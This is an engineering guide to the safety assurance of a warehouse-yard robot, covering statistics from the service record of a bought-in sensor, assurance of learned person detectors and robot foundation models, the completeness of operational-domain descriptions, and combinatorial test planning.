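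A slightly better calculation treats the record as a whole. If condition i takes up a share qᵢ of the record and a share pᵢ of the time at the new site, the 95% limit is

limit = (3 / t) × the largest value of pᵢ / qᵢ

For rain, the ratio is 20% divided by 2%, or 10, so the limit is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, still with 95% confidence. The formula assumes the worst case the record allows, in which every failure happens in the condition the record covers least. If the record contains no snow and the site has any, q is zero and the formula gives no limit, however many dry hours the sensor has.

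The record has too few rainy hours to show whether the sensor works badly in rain. The integrator could keep the robot from reversing in the rain, but it would still need another 60,000 dry hours, because those recorded so far give 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. Alternatively, it could wait for 540,000 more rainy hours, which would take a hundred sensors in similarly wet yards about three years.

Testing in rain may be quicker. Suppose someone is behind the reversing robot at most once in every 50 hours of rain. A sensor that missed one such person in 25,000 would then fail 8 × 10⁻⁷ times per rainy hour, which adds 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate. Including the dry contribution brings the total to just under 10⁻⁶. Showing this at the same 90% joint confidence takes 75,000 tests without a miss, or 52 days at one test a minute.

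ONR requires that such tests represent real use in the right proportions, that each starts with the device in the same state, and that no test affects another. A rig that shows the sensor the same dummy in the same spray 75,000 times would not meet these conditions. The dummies need different clothing, positions and speeds, and the spray has to vary as rain does in the yard.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software is not fully consistent about when a component's operating record applies to a new use. For pre-existing software, it allows differences between the old and new use if the operator accounts for them. Its chapter on operating experience gives credit only if the functions and the range of inputs are demonstrably the same. The stricter rule would exclude the infrared sensor's record from use in the wet yard. The calculation by weather is a reasonable way to meet the milder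 rule, but it covers only differences that the integrator has thought of and that someone recorded. Few suppliers are likely to know how many hours their customers operated the sensor in wet conditions.

### Doubts about the record

The formula 3/t also depends on the record being honest and on its hours being comparable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*, and recommend writing defeaters into the safety case next to the evidence that addresses them. This is a good way to handle the weaknesses of a service record.

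Customers may not report some failures, such as when a robot fails to detect someone who then steps aside unhurt. If they report only a fraction r of failures, the limit rises to 3/(rt). If they report one in five, 3 million hours without a reported failure give a limit of only 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The integrator can estimate r by fitting some robots with cameras and comparing the footage with the reports.

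The supplier may also have changed the product. If 2.7 million of the hours belong to earlier firmware, the current version has only 300,000, and its limit is 10⁻⁵. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts hours from another version only if an analysis shows that the changes did not affect the relevant parts of the software. The 61508 Association asks for a quantitative argument before anyone combines hours from different releases. If the supplier cannot list the differences between its releases, the integrator has no basis for the analysis or the argument.

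The hours may not be independent either. A thousand sensors on identical conveyor lines, with the same boxes passing under the same lamps, produce mostly duplicate evidence. If every five hours provide only as much evidence as one independent hour, the limit is again five times as high. Hours with nobody near the sensor are similarly weak evidence, because there was no person to miss.

The integrator should therefore ask the supplier for more than a total before relying on a record. The task force's list of useful data includes the number of systems, the functions customers used, the range of inputs, the number and type of demands, the dates of releases and errors, and the time since the last serious error.

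### Bayesian replies

Researchers including Littlewood, Strigini and Bishop have approached these problems with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief, called a *prior*, and updates it with evidence. The usual difficulty is stating the prior, because a full one assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can honestly say what theirs is. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, which doesn't require a full prior. The assessor states only what they can defend, and the method uses the prior that fits that statement and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

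A simple case shows how it works. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a part's failure rate is no higher than a very good value a, and says nothing about the rest. The aim is to show that the rate is no higher than a target b. The most pessimistic prior puts the probability θ exactly at a and the remaining 1 − θ just above b. After t hours without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the part meets the target is at least

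θe^(−at) / (θe^(−at) + (1 − θ)e^(−bt))

With a = 10⁻⁷ and b = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the hours needed for 95% confidence are as follows.

| Confidence θ before seeing the record | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |

The method substantially reduces the required hours only if the assessor is already fairly confident. That confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a review of the supplier's development process or an analysis of the code, so the two nuclear lines of evidence and the service record support one another. The infrared sensor's supplier discloses nothing, so an assessor would struggle to justify even 50% confidence, and the method would then require more hours than the plain 3/t calculation.

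*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes another version, from a 2013 paper by Strigini and Povyakalo. This version gives the lowest probability that a system will complete its next m executions without failing, given that the last n succeeded and that earlier evidence suggests high reliability. That probability may be more useful than a failure rate to an operator who wants to know whether a fleet will operate through next year without failing.

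Some of the work also addresses the doubts about dependent tests and changed versions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* assesses reliability conservatively without assuming independent tests, and Salako and Zhao examine what happens when tests may be correlated. For changed versions, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 2018 paper by Zhao, Littlewood, Strigini and others that uses experience with earlier, similar systems to support confidence that new software has no faults. None of these methods can recover data on unreported failures.

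In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues considered changes of environment, including a system's move to a new environment after operating elsewhere. The assessor needs some belief about how the two environments are related. Suppose that, before seeing the record, an assessor is 90% confident that rain makes no difference to the infrared sensor. In the worst case allowed by the other 10%, the sensor never fails in dry weather but fails just over 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per rainy hour, which is enough to miss the target at the new site. That sensor would still have a 74% chance of completing 60,000 rainy hours without a failure. The clean record therefore raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to at most about 92%, and the millions of dry hours cannot raise it further.

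*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) takes a more direct approach for automated vehicles that move from one operating domain to another. It counts failure-free operation in the old domain at a reduced weight, adds the evidence from the new domain and applies conservative Bayesian inference to the total. The paper demonstrates the method with a numerical example, not a trial with vehicles.

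The result depends heavily on the weight, which the assessor has to justify. For the wet yard, the calculation by weather suggests a weight of 0.1 for the 3 million old hours, because its limit of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ is what 300,000 hours at the new site would give. This weight is also the ratio of the 2% rain in the record to the 20% at the site. An assessor who chose 0.5 because the sites "seem broadly similar" would overstate the evidence by a factor of five.

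For a single robot, three years of extra service or 75,000 rain tests would cost far more than a second certified scanner. The integrator in the example should buy the scanner or have the robot turn on the spot.

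## Judging a bought-in learned model

The example robot's person detector is a neural network that its supplier trained on photographs of people. On a wet floor, the laser scanner alone can protect a walking person only if the robot is moving at 0.70 m/s or less. When the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, it therefore relies on the detector to spot people early enough for it to slow to 0.70 m/s before they come within the scanner's 4 m field.

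None of the three IEC 61508 routes suits this part well, because there is no specification to check it against. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, explain that developers of learned models typically replace a detailed specification with a representative set of data. No document requires the detector to recognise a crouching worker in a rain hood, and its ability to do so depends largely on whether the training photographs included people like that.

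Reading the code does not help much either. An assessor can review the program that runs a neural network like any other software, but the network's behaviour comes from its parameters, often millions of numbers set in training. Engineers can normally design tests around a program's structure because it roughly follows the structure of the problem. A trained network's structure does not, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report also warns that developers cannot treat risks one at a time. If they add photographs of people in rain hoods to the training set, the detector may get worse at recognising other people.

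The training data is the best evidence of what the model learned, but a buyer rarely sees it. A supplier may provide the trained parameters, a short description and a score on a public benchmark.

### The York guidance from the buyer's side

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the same York group as SACE, gives a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. The method produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system. AMLAS assumes that the safety engineers work alongside the people who train the model. The table shows what changes when the integrator buys a finished model.

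| AMLAS stage | What the buyer can supply | What usually only the supplier has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | the component's safety requirements, and descriptions of the robot and site | the model's intended inputs and limits |
| 2. Safety requirements for the model | measurable requirements, and a check that they fit the robot | whether anyone trained the model to meet them |
| 3. Data | a test set from the site | the training photographs, their labels and their gaps |
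| 4. Learning | nothing, unless the buyer retrains the model | design choices and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | tests against the requirements from stage 2 | the means to correct what the tests reveal |
| 6. Deployment | integration and tests on the finished robot | little |

In stage 1, the integrator works out what the robot needs from the detector, without yet mentioning neural networks. Suppose the detector takes 0.4 s to confirm a person, and the robot then slows from 1.0 to 0.70 m/s at 0.5 m/s², which takes another 0.6 s. During that second, the robot and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s come about 2.5 m closer together. The robot must finish slowing before they are 4 m apart, so the detector must start recognising the person at least 6.5 m away. The integrator adds a small margin and requires the detector to recognise every adult, standing or crouching, at 7 m on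 a wet floor.

Stage 2 turns this into something an engineer can measure in the model's output. In the AMLAS example for a self-driving car, a requirement to identify pedestrians in their correct position becomes a requirement that no box the model draws round a pedestrian is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. For the example robot, the requirement might be that the model draws a box round the person in at least three of any 12 consecutive frames (0.4 s of video at 30 frames per second).

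Hawkins and colleagues let the integrator set less demanding requirements for the model if a component without machine learning shares the work, as the scanner does here. They also take human oversight into account, but warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

Stages 3 and 4 cause the most trouble. A buyer can ask the supplier where and when it took the photographs, who labelled them, how many show people crouching, at night or in the rain, and which cameras it used. If the supplier won't answer, the safety case has a gap that the buyer cannot fill. The sensor template from Bloomfield and colleagues has a similar problem, because it bases confidence on both trials and the development process, and the buyer can provide evidence only from trials.

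AMLAS is also iterative. After a failed test at stage 5, developers can go back to collect more data or train the model again, whereas a buyer can only report the failure and hope for a new release. The buyer can still run the tests, but the test photographs must be independent of the training set. Nobody outside the supplier can tell whether a public photograph was used in training, so the buyer can avoid this problem by taking new photographs on the site after the model's release.

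At stage 6, the component is the model together with the computer that runs it. An integrator who moves the detector to a cheaper processor or compresses it to run faster has to repeat the tests on the new combination.

The York Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* links to three worked cases, on satellite detection of wildfires, the pedestrian-braking system and sepsis treatment, but none on an industrial robot. AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that AMLAS does not directly fit models that learn by trial and error, and adapts it, with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding as the example. An integrator whose legged chassis learned to walk by trial and error would need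 the adapted version.

### What the standards add

Mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives engineers a way to classify uses of AI. It is a technical report that offers guidance, so an integrator cannot claim conformity with it as they could with a standard.

The report grades each use of AI by its influence on safety. At level A1, the AI is part of the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. At A2, it is part of that system but only supports it, for example with diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use during development. At level C, the AI has only an indirect effect on a safety function, and at level D it has none because the designers have isolated it.

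A separate grade, from Class I to Class III, covers the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods, such as extra verification. For Class III, nobody knew of an adequate set of methods when the report came out. The libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network is more likely to be Class II or III.

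As long as the robot relies on the detector to slow down in the wet, the detector is at level A1. If the integrator caps the speed so that the scanner alone is sufficient, the detector drops to level C. It still affects safety indirectly, because a robot that slows early triggers the scanner less often. A Class II model at level C still needs some AI-specific measures. Only level D allows a model to keep learning in service.

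For test data, the report has four criteria, which the integrator can apply to the crouching worker in a rain hood:

- The test set includes such workers, because the hazard analysis identified them.
- It covers reasonable variations, such as hoods of different colours, people facing away and people half hidden by a pallet.
- It has enough examples, and they differ enough from one another.
- The result stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as a slightly brighter sky.

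The report also discusses labelling large amounts of test data by comparing the outputs of two models, but warns that this is likely to fail if both learned from the same source. Two detectors from different suppliers may well share a public training set, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

A successor that sets requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is being developed. BSI describes it as covering all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, lists Part 1 (requirements) and Part 2 (guidance) as planned documents. An integrator can use the drafts to prepare, but they are no firmer a basis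 for a safety case than the draft standard for balancing robots.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, is also changing. On 10 February, ISO (2026) registered proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements, both at the earliest stage of its process. A robot integrator can borrow ideas from ISO/PAS 8800, but it does not apply to a robot in a storage hall.

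### Foundation models for robots

A robot foundation model is a large network, trained on varied data, that a user can adapt to new tasks or robots with little engineering. Many take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Such a model is harder to judge than a person detector because the buyer has to define safe movement for every task someone might request. This problem arises for the example robot if the integrator adds an arm to open valves or move boxes.

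Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed how ready these models are for industry. They drew up 149 criteria in 11 groups from the industrial literature and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects. A language model, GPT-5.1, made the 48,276 yes-or-no decisions. They gave it one paper and one criterion at a time and told it to answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes.

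The highest-rated model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12%. The next four scored about 11%.

| Group of criteria | Models that meet at least one | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 76% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | 75% | 9.9% |
| Data requirements and usage | 71% | 9.7% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17% | 1.6% |
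| Cost and integration | 7% | 0.8% |
| Interaction with people | 5% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 5% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3% | 0.3% |

Only one of the 324 models met the criterion for reacting to safety problems in real time. The pattern hardly changed from year to year, so newer models were not closing the safety gap.

To check the language model's decisions, an expert independently judged three of the papers and agreed with it on 96.6% of 447 decisions. Always answering no would have produced 93% agreement, because the expert found only 31 criteria met. The language model found 32, of which 24 were the same. Kube and colleagues describe their scores as cautious lower bounds, but in this check the language model missed seven criteria and wrongly counted eight as met, so the errors almost cancelled out. The totals therefore look about right, but a single yes or no for a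 particular model is less dependable.

The scores measure what research papers report, not how often robots hurt people. Some criteria concern the surrounding software or the documentation, which a supplier might have but not describe in a paper. Even so, a buyer should expect to produce nearly all the safety evidence for such a model.

### When the light, the people or the site change

Claims about flexibility need particular care. In the same assessment, 101 of the 324 papers met a criterion for generalising to varied surroundings, but only 14 met a stricter one for staying robust and adapting to them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that evidence for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change, and that averages can hide rare failures.

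An average detection rate can be very misleading. Suppose a supplier tests a detector on 1,000 people, of whom 980 are standing and 20 are crouching in rain hoods. The detector finds everyone who is standing but only half of those crouching, so the supplier correctly reports a detection rate of 99%. In a yard where one person in five is a crouching worker in a hood, the same detector finds 90%, so its miss rate is ten times higher. The integrator should therefore ask for results by posture, clothing, distance and light, and treat a single overall figure as nearly useless.

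An integrator can find out how a change of conditions affects the detector on its own site by testing the same people under both conditions. Suppose 20 people each walk the same path in daylight and again at 20 lux, the lowest light that the operational domain allows. The detector finds all 20 in daylight and misses six in the dim light. If light made no difference, each of the six misses would be equally likely on either walk, and the chance that all six would occur on the dim one would be 1 in 64. Twenty people are enough to reveal a large effect because each person is compared with themselves, but they are far too few to show that the detector is safe in daylight.

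### Ten people are not 3,000 tests

Video makes it easy to overestimate how much testing someone has done. Suppose ten people each walk past the robot once, the camera records 300 frames of each, and the detector finds the person in all 3,000 frames. If each frame counts as a test, the zero-failure rule of 3 divided by the number of tests seems to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses the person in no more than 0.1% of frames.

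But consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show the same person in the same coat and the same light. If the detector recognises someone in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so the later frames add little. What the integrator has is closer to ten tests than to 3,000. For so few, the exact formula is better than the rule of 3. If p is the probability of missing a person, the 95% limit comes from

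(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A detector that overlooks one person in four would still pass this test about 6% of the time.

The truth may lie somewhere between the two figures. Statisticians describe how alike the frames of one person are by a correlation ρ, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for frames that always give the same result. With m frames of each person and N frames in total, the equivalent number of independent tests is roughly

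N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent tests | 95% limit on misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 752 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a correlation ρ of 0.1 makes the limit about 30 times higher. The integrator can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, so they have no basis for choosing a favourable row and should use 26%. To show that the detector misses no more than 5% of people, the integrator needs to test it on 59 people without a miss. To show that it misses no more than 1%, they need 299.

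The people may not be independent of one another either. Ten colleagues who walk past on the same dry afternoon, all in the company's yellow vests, are ten samples of faces and builds but only one of weather and clothing. The integrator should spread the walks over different days, hours and seasons. It should count a test as failed only if the robot has not slowed in time, since a few missed frames are harmless if the robot detects the person in enough of the others.

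### What the integrator can do

*Testing on the site* is necessary whatever else the integrator decides. The main burden is time, since 299 varied encounters may take weeks and winter conditions can be tested only in winter. The integrator must keep the test photographs out of any later training, or they will no longer be independent.

Narrowing the domain can make a weak detector acceptable. If the detector fails below 50 lux, the integrator can install lamps or keep the robot indoors after dark. If it fails on people in rain hoods, the site can issue bright hoods and test the detector on them. Someone on the site has to enforce each restriction, and a visitor without the right hood is outside the domain.

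*Retraining* with photographs from the yard may correct the failures directly. The integrator then takes on the developer's work in AMLAS stages 3 and 4, but still does not know what was in the original training set. It must also repeat every earlier test, because new examples can make the model worse at what it already did well. The amount of data needed to retrain a robot foundation model varies with the task. OpenVLA, an open model, needs between 10 and 150 demonstrations for a new task. GPT-5.1 classified this as little data, but the human expert did not.

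*Removing the model from the safety function* means designing the robot so that nobody gets hurt if the model fails. The example robot can do this by travelling at no more than 0.70 m/s wherever the floor may be wet, a limit that the certified motor drives enforce. If the whole route is wet, a 90-minute patrol covers 3.8 km instead of 5.4 km. The detector can stay on the robot and slow it further, as long as the detector cannot raise the limit.

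### Should a learned model carry a safety function?

The best argument for using a learned model is that simpler sensors cannot detect some hazards. The scanner's flat beam, for example, can miss a person lying on the ramp. Paterson and colleagues see the strength of machine learning in such problems, which conventional software handles badly. The hazard remains if the model is left out, and a camera that finds 95% of fallen people may prevent injuries that a certified scanner would not. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* also shows that engineers can set out a structured safety case for a learned pedestrian detector.

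The argument against is mainly the number of test encounters needed. Suppose the robot meets one person an hour, and the integrator wants missed people to cause fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper end of the PL d band. The robot depends on the detector only on wet floors. If the floor is wet a fifth of the time, the integrator would need about 600,000 independent encounters on wet floors without a miss, compared with 3 million if the robot always depended on the detector. At 100 encounters a day, 600,000 would take over 16 years. The integrator cannot reduce the number further by assuming that most people would step aside, because the PL d target already accounts for their chance to avoid the robot.

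A learned model's failures also tend to repeat. A detector that cannot recognise a particular rain hood will miss it on every lap until someone notices, whereas a worn contactor may fail once and then be replaced. Surroundings and clothing also change, so a good result from the first winter may not hold in the fifth.

For the example robot, the argument against using a learned model is much stronger, since a lower speed in the wet gives the same protection with parts that are already certified. The choice is less clear for a robot that has to find people lying on the ground outdoors. Its integrator could reasonably add a learned detector as extra protection, claim only the miss rate that the tests support, and design the rest of the robot so that the remaining risk is acceptable without the detector.

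## Showing that the operating description is complete and tested

The example robot's domain table has ten elements, each with a limit and a reason. A reviewer who agrees with every row can still ask what is missing. To answer, the integrator has to support three claims:

- The description includes every element and attribute that could affect safety.
- The integrator has identified every relevant scenario that those elements can produce.
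- Tests cover the elements and the scenarios.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose the table lists the ramp, wet ground and people, but nobody has considered a person slipping on the wet ramp and sliding towards the robot. All the elements are listed, but a scenario is missing. If someone does consider the slip but the tests use only upright dummies, the third claim fails. A test programme can also cover 100% of a list that omits forklifts, so a coverage figure supports only the third claim.

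### The scenarios nobody identified

Hawkins and colleagues draw the problem as nested sets. The largest contains every scenario that could occur in the real world, and a smaller one contains those that people know about. The boundary of the operational domain encloses the scenarios the robot may meet. Inside it, the diagram shows identified scenarios in green and unidentified ones, which are the dangerous ones, in red.

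An integrator can shrink the red area by finding more scenarios, which moves them to green one at a time, or by narrowing the domain, which removes many at once, including those nobody has thought of. For example, a rule that keeps forklifts off the site during patrols also excludes a forklift with a broken headlamp that is carrying a mirror, a scenario that probably nobody would have listed.

Neither method eliminates the red area, because nobody can list every scenario in an open yard. A reviewer should reject an unqualified claim that the list is complete. The integrator has to limit the claim to a particular site and period, name the methods behind it, and estimate how much those methods missed. Hawkins and colleagues also cite the red area as a reason to design for resilience, so that the robot can adapt safely to unanticipated events.

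### Expert review and hazard analysis

Expert reviewers are most useful for finding missing elements. If they write their lists separately before they meet, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many elements they have all missed. Suppose one reviewer walks the example site and lists 30 things that could affect safety. Another lists 24, of which 18 are also on the first list. The first reviewer therefore found 75% of the second reviewer's items. If the first reviewer also found 75% of all the items, there are 40 in total. Together they found 36, so about four are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking animals and recapturing them.

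This estimate is too low if the reviewers overlook the same things, as two robotics engineers from the same firm might. A night-shift cleaner who knows where the floor stays wet and which doors staff prop open may be a better second reviewer than another engineer.

Hazard analysis starts from the list of elements and looks for harmful decisions. Hawkins and colleagues break each scenario into steps where the robot has to either answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is on its path, or choose an action. The analyst then considers every combination of the actual situation, the robot's belief about it and the available actions. If an object may or may not be there, the belief may be right or wrong, and four actions are possible, there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 cases.

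| Object on the path | Robot detects an object | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | continues at the same speed | collision |
| yes | yes | continues more slowly | less severe collision |
| yes | yes | steers round it | safe |
| yes | yes | stops and waits | possible obstruction |
| yes | no | continues at the same speed | collision |
| no | no | continues at the same speed | safe |

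Stopping can also cause harm. In another of their examples, a car at a roundabout wrongly detects a cyclist and stops, and the vehicle behind may hit it. The example robot might mistake a reflection in a puddle for an obstacle and stop in a doorway that people need in a fire. The analyst also varies the surroundings, since a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could make the impact faster.

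This analysis can reveal missing scenarios, but it rarely reveals missing elements because it takes its elements from the domain model. For example, if the model omits glass, the table will not contain a glass wall.

### Models of cause and effect

A causal model records which conditions change which others. For example, when the robot enters the warm hall, condensation can form on its camera lens as well as on the scanner's window. Condensation on the lens blurs the image and delays the person detector. The domain table has a row for the window but none for the lens. An engineer who draws the chain from temperature to detection will notice the missing row.

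*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou et al., 2026) proposes a formal version of the operating description. Its models cover conditions in the environment and inside the system, and combine fixed constraints, probabilities and causes in a form that people can interpret and software can check. The aim is to trace hazards and derive safety requirements from one consistent description. The examples are from automated driving, so an integrator would still have to find out whether the method is practical for a small yard robot.

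The main reason to model causes is that correlations in past data can mislead. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) notes that a predictive model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to safety when visibility itself gets worse.

For the example robot, the correlation could even have the wrong sign. Suppose the robot has 4 near misses per 1,000 encounters in clear weather, and in fog it would have 20 at full speed and 2 at reduced speed. If the shift supervisor reduces the speed for 95% of foggy encounters, the log will show 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 near misses per 1,000 foggy encounters, which makes fog look safer than clear weather. An integrator who removed the speed rule on this evidence would raise the near-miss rate in fog about sevenfold.

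The arrows in a causal model still represent what the engineers believe. If nobody knows that a particular floor polish interferes with the LiDAR, the model will omit the polish, just as the table did.

### What field logs can add

Logs contain events that no reviewer imagined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes two comparisons for road vehicles that an integrator could adapt. The first compares the scenarios extracted from driving data with the operational domain, to find conditions with no data. The second compares the scenarios with the driving data, to find recorded details that the scenarios leave out.

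The first comparison might show that the example robot's log has no encounters on the ramp at temperatures below freezing. The second might find forty unexplained swerves near the loading bay that match no scenario on the list. Both comparisons measure coverage, and *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* leaves measuring completeness to future research.

If a robot's software creates a log entry only when it detects something, the log will never include an object that the sensors cannot detect, however often the robot passes it. The integrator therefore needs a second source of data, such as fixed cameras on the site, and should ask staff about close calls.

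### Simulation and physical trials

Simulation is good for finding dangerous timing and rare combinations because a computer can run thousands of variations overnight without putting anyone at risk. But the integrator has to choose the variations well. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, tested software for a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry point. To avoid wasting runs on impossible starting positions, they first worked out which ones the robot could physically reach, then divided the reachable space into a grid of cells.

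Random sampling and a genetic search, which concentrates on promising cases, revealed failure patterns that running a test in every cell of the grid did not. Tests based on a domain table can miss failures in the same way. If one cell is "20 to 100 lux", a test at 60 lux covers it, but the person detector may fail at 21 lux. The integrator should add tests near the edges of each range and at random points inside it.

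A simulated run may also be invalid. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing automated driving in simulation, records whether each run's outcome is acceptable as test evidence. It then combines coverage of single categories and coverage of pairs into one weighted figure, which can hide untested pairs. With equal weights, full coverage of the single categories and 60% coverage of the pairs average 80%, and one of the missing pairs could be the wet ramp.

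Physical trials reveal errors in the simulator, such as the wrong tyre grip or unrealistic reflections from wet concrete. Because these trials are slow and expensive, the integrator can run a small set of cases both physically and in the simulator and compare the results. If the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 1.2 m on the wet floor and the robot takes 1.5 m, the simulated wet runs do not count as evidence until the integrator has corrected the friction model and repeated the comparison. Agreement on a wet floor is no evidence about ice, which needs its own trial. Some trials would be too dangerous with people, such as a worker slipping in front of the robot, so the integrator has to use dummies or rely on the simulator for those.

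### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the integrator describes each test by ten attributes, such as rain, light, slope and payload, with four values each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At 15 minutes per physical trial, testing them all would take about 30 years without a break.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering all small groups of values instead. For n attributes with v values each, NIST, the US measurement and standards institute, gives the number of different groups of t values as

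vᵗ × n! / (t! (n − t)!)

Each test sets all ten attributes at once, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering the 720 pairs therefore takes at least 16 tests. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups.

| Attributes in each group | Groups of values to cover | Minimum tests by simple division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

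The simple minimum assumes that no group occurs twice, which is not always possible. Mathematicians call a set of tests that covers every group of a given size a *covering array*. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) quote a lower limit of 19 tests for covering all pairs when there are six or more attributes with four values each. By computer search, they also found an array of 24 tests that covers all pairs for 12 such attributes. Deleting two attributes leaves a plan for ten, so the smallest possible plan for ten has between 19 and 24 tests. At 15 minutes each, 24 trials take only six hours.

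Those 24 tests include every pair of conditions, such as a wet floor and the ramp, but at most 2,880 of the 7,680 triples (37.5%). They may not include a full payload on the wet ramp.

The integrator can change this by defining the attributes differently. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, explains that treating a type of disturbance and its strength as separate factors allows fewer tests but guarantees less. The integrator can do the opposite and merge slope and wetness into one attribute called "ground", with the values dry level, wet level, dry ramp and wet ramp. A plan that covers all pairs then has to combine the wet ramp with every payload.

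The plan must also leave out impossible combinations, such as snow at 30 °C. If one such pair makes a test impossible to run, the other 44 pairs in that test may go untested too.

### How many factors combine in a failure

Testing small groups of values together is enough only if failures depend on few factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two factors triggered most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. In one web server, a single value caused about 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST has seen no failure that needed more than six factors, and several studies found that covering groups of four to six values detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive"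 but accepts that it may miss some defects.

This evidence comes largely from conventional software, where programmers write conditions that involve few variables, such as altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2. A neural network's failures, however, may depend on something the integrator did not define as an attribute, such as the pattern on a rain hood.

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* gives a fatal crash as an example of a rare combination of conditions. A car in autonomous mode hit a white truck against a bright sky, and the truck's height and its angle to the car also mattered. A test plan that covered only pairs of conditions could have included a white truck against a bright sky, but only at a harmless angle. For autonomous systems, NIST recommends covering combinations of five to seven values. However, NIST's course material on autonomy still lists as an open question whether failures of autonomous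 systems also involve only one to six factors.

NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which covering triples found all the listed fault types in automated driving systems. Random and search-based testing did not find them all in every experiment. This is some evidence for covering triples in simulation, but it cannot show that cameras in a wet yard will behave as they do in simulation.

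For learned image models, *TestifAI* (Arif et al., 2026) provides a useful check for whether operating conditions interact. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people in rain and 80% in dim light. If the two effects are independent, it should find 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% in rain and dim light together. A much lower result means that the conditions interact, so the integrator cannot rely on testing them separately.

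Their software runs all tests with one or two disturbances, such as blur and brightness, and trains a second model to predict the results for three or four. On five image and language tasks, the error in the average prediction was below 7%, and the method cut runs of the model being tested by 60–80%. This suggests that many effects of larger combinations can be predicted from smaller ones. But the average can be good even if the model performs very badly on one combination, and an error of even a few percentage points is too large if the detector may miss no more than 1% of people. An integrator could use the predictions to choose which combinations to test, but not to replace the tests.

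Each combination also needs repeated tests. Showing a miss rate of no more than 5% requires 59 people per combination, or 1,416 for all 24. The integrator can run each of the 24 tests once to find gross faults, then concentrate the repetitions on the combinations that look worst.

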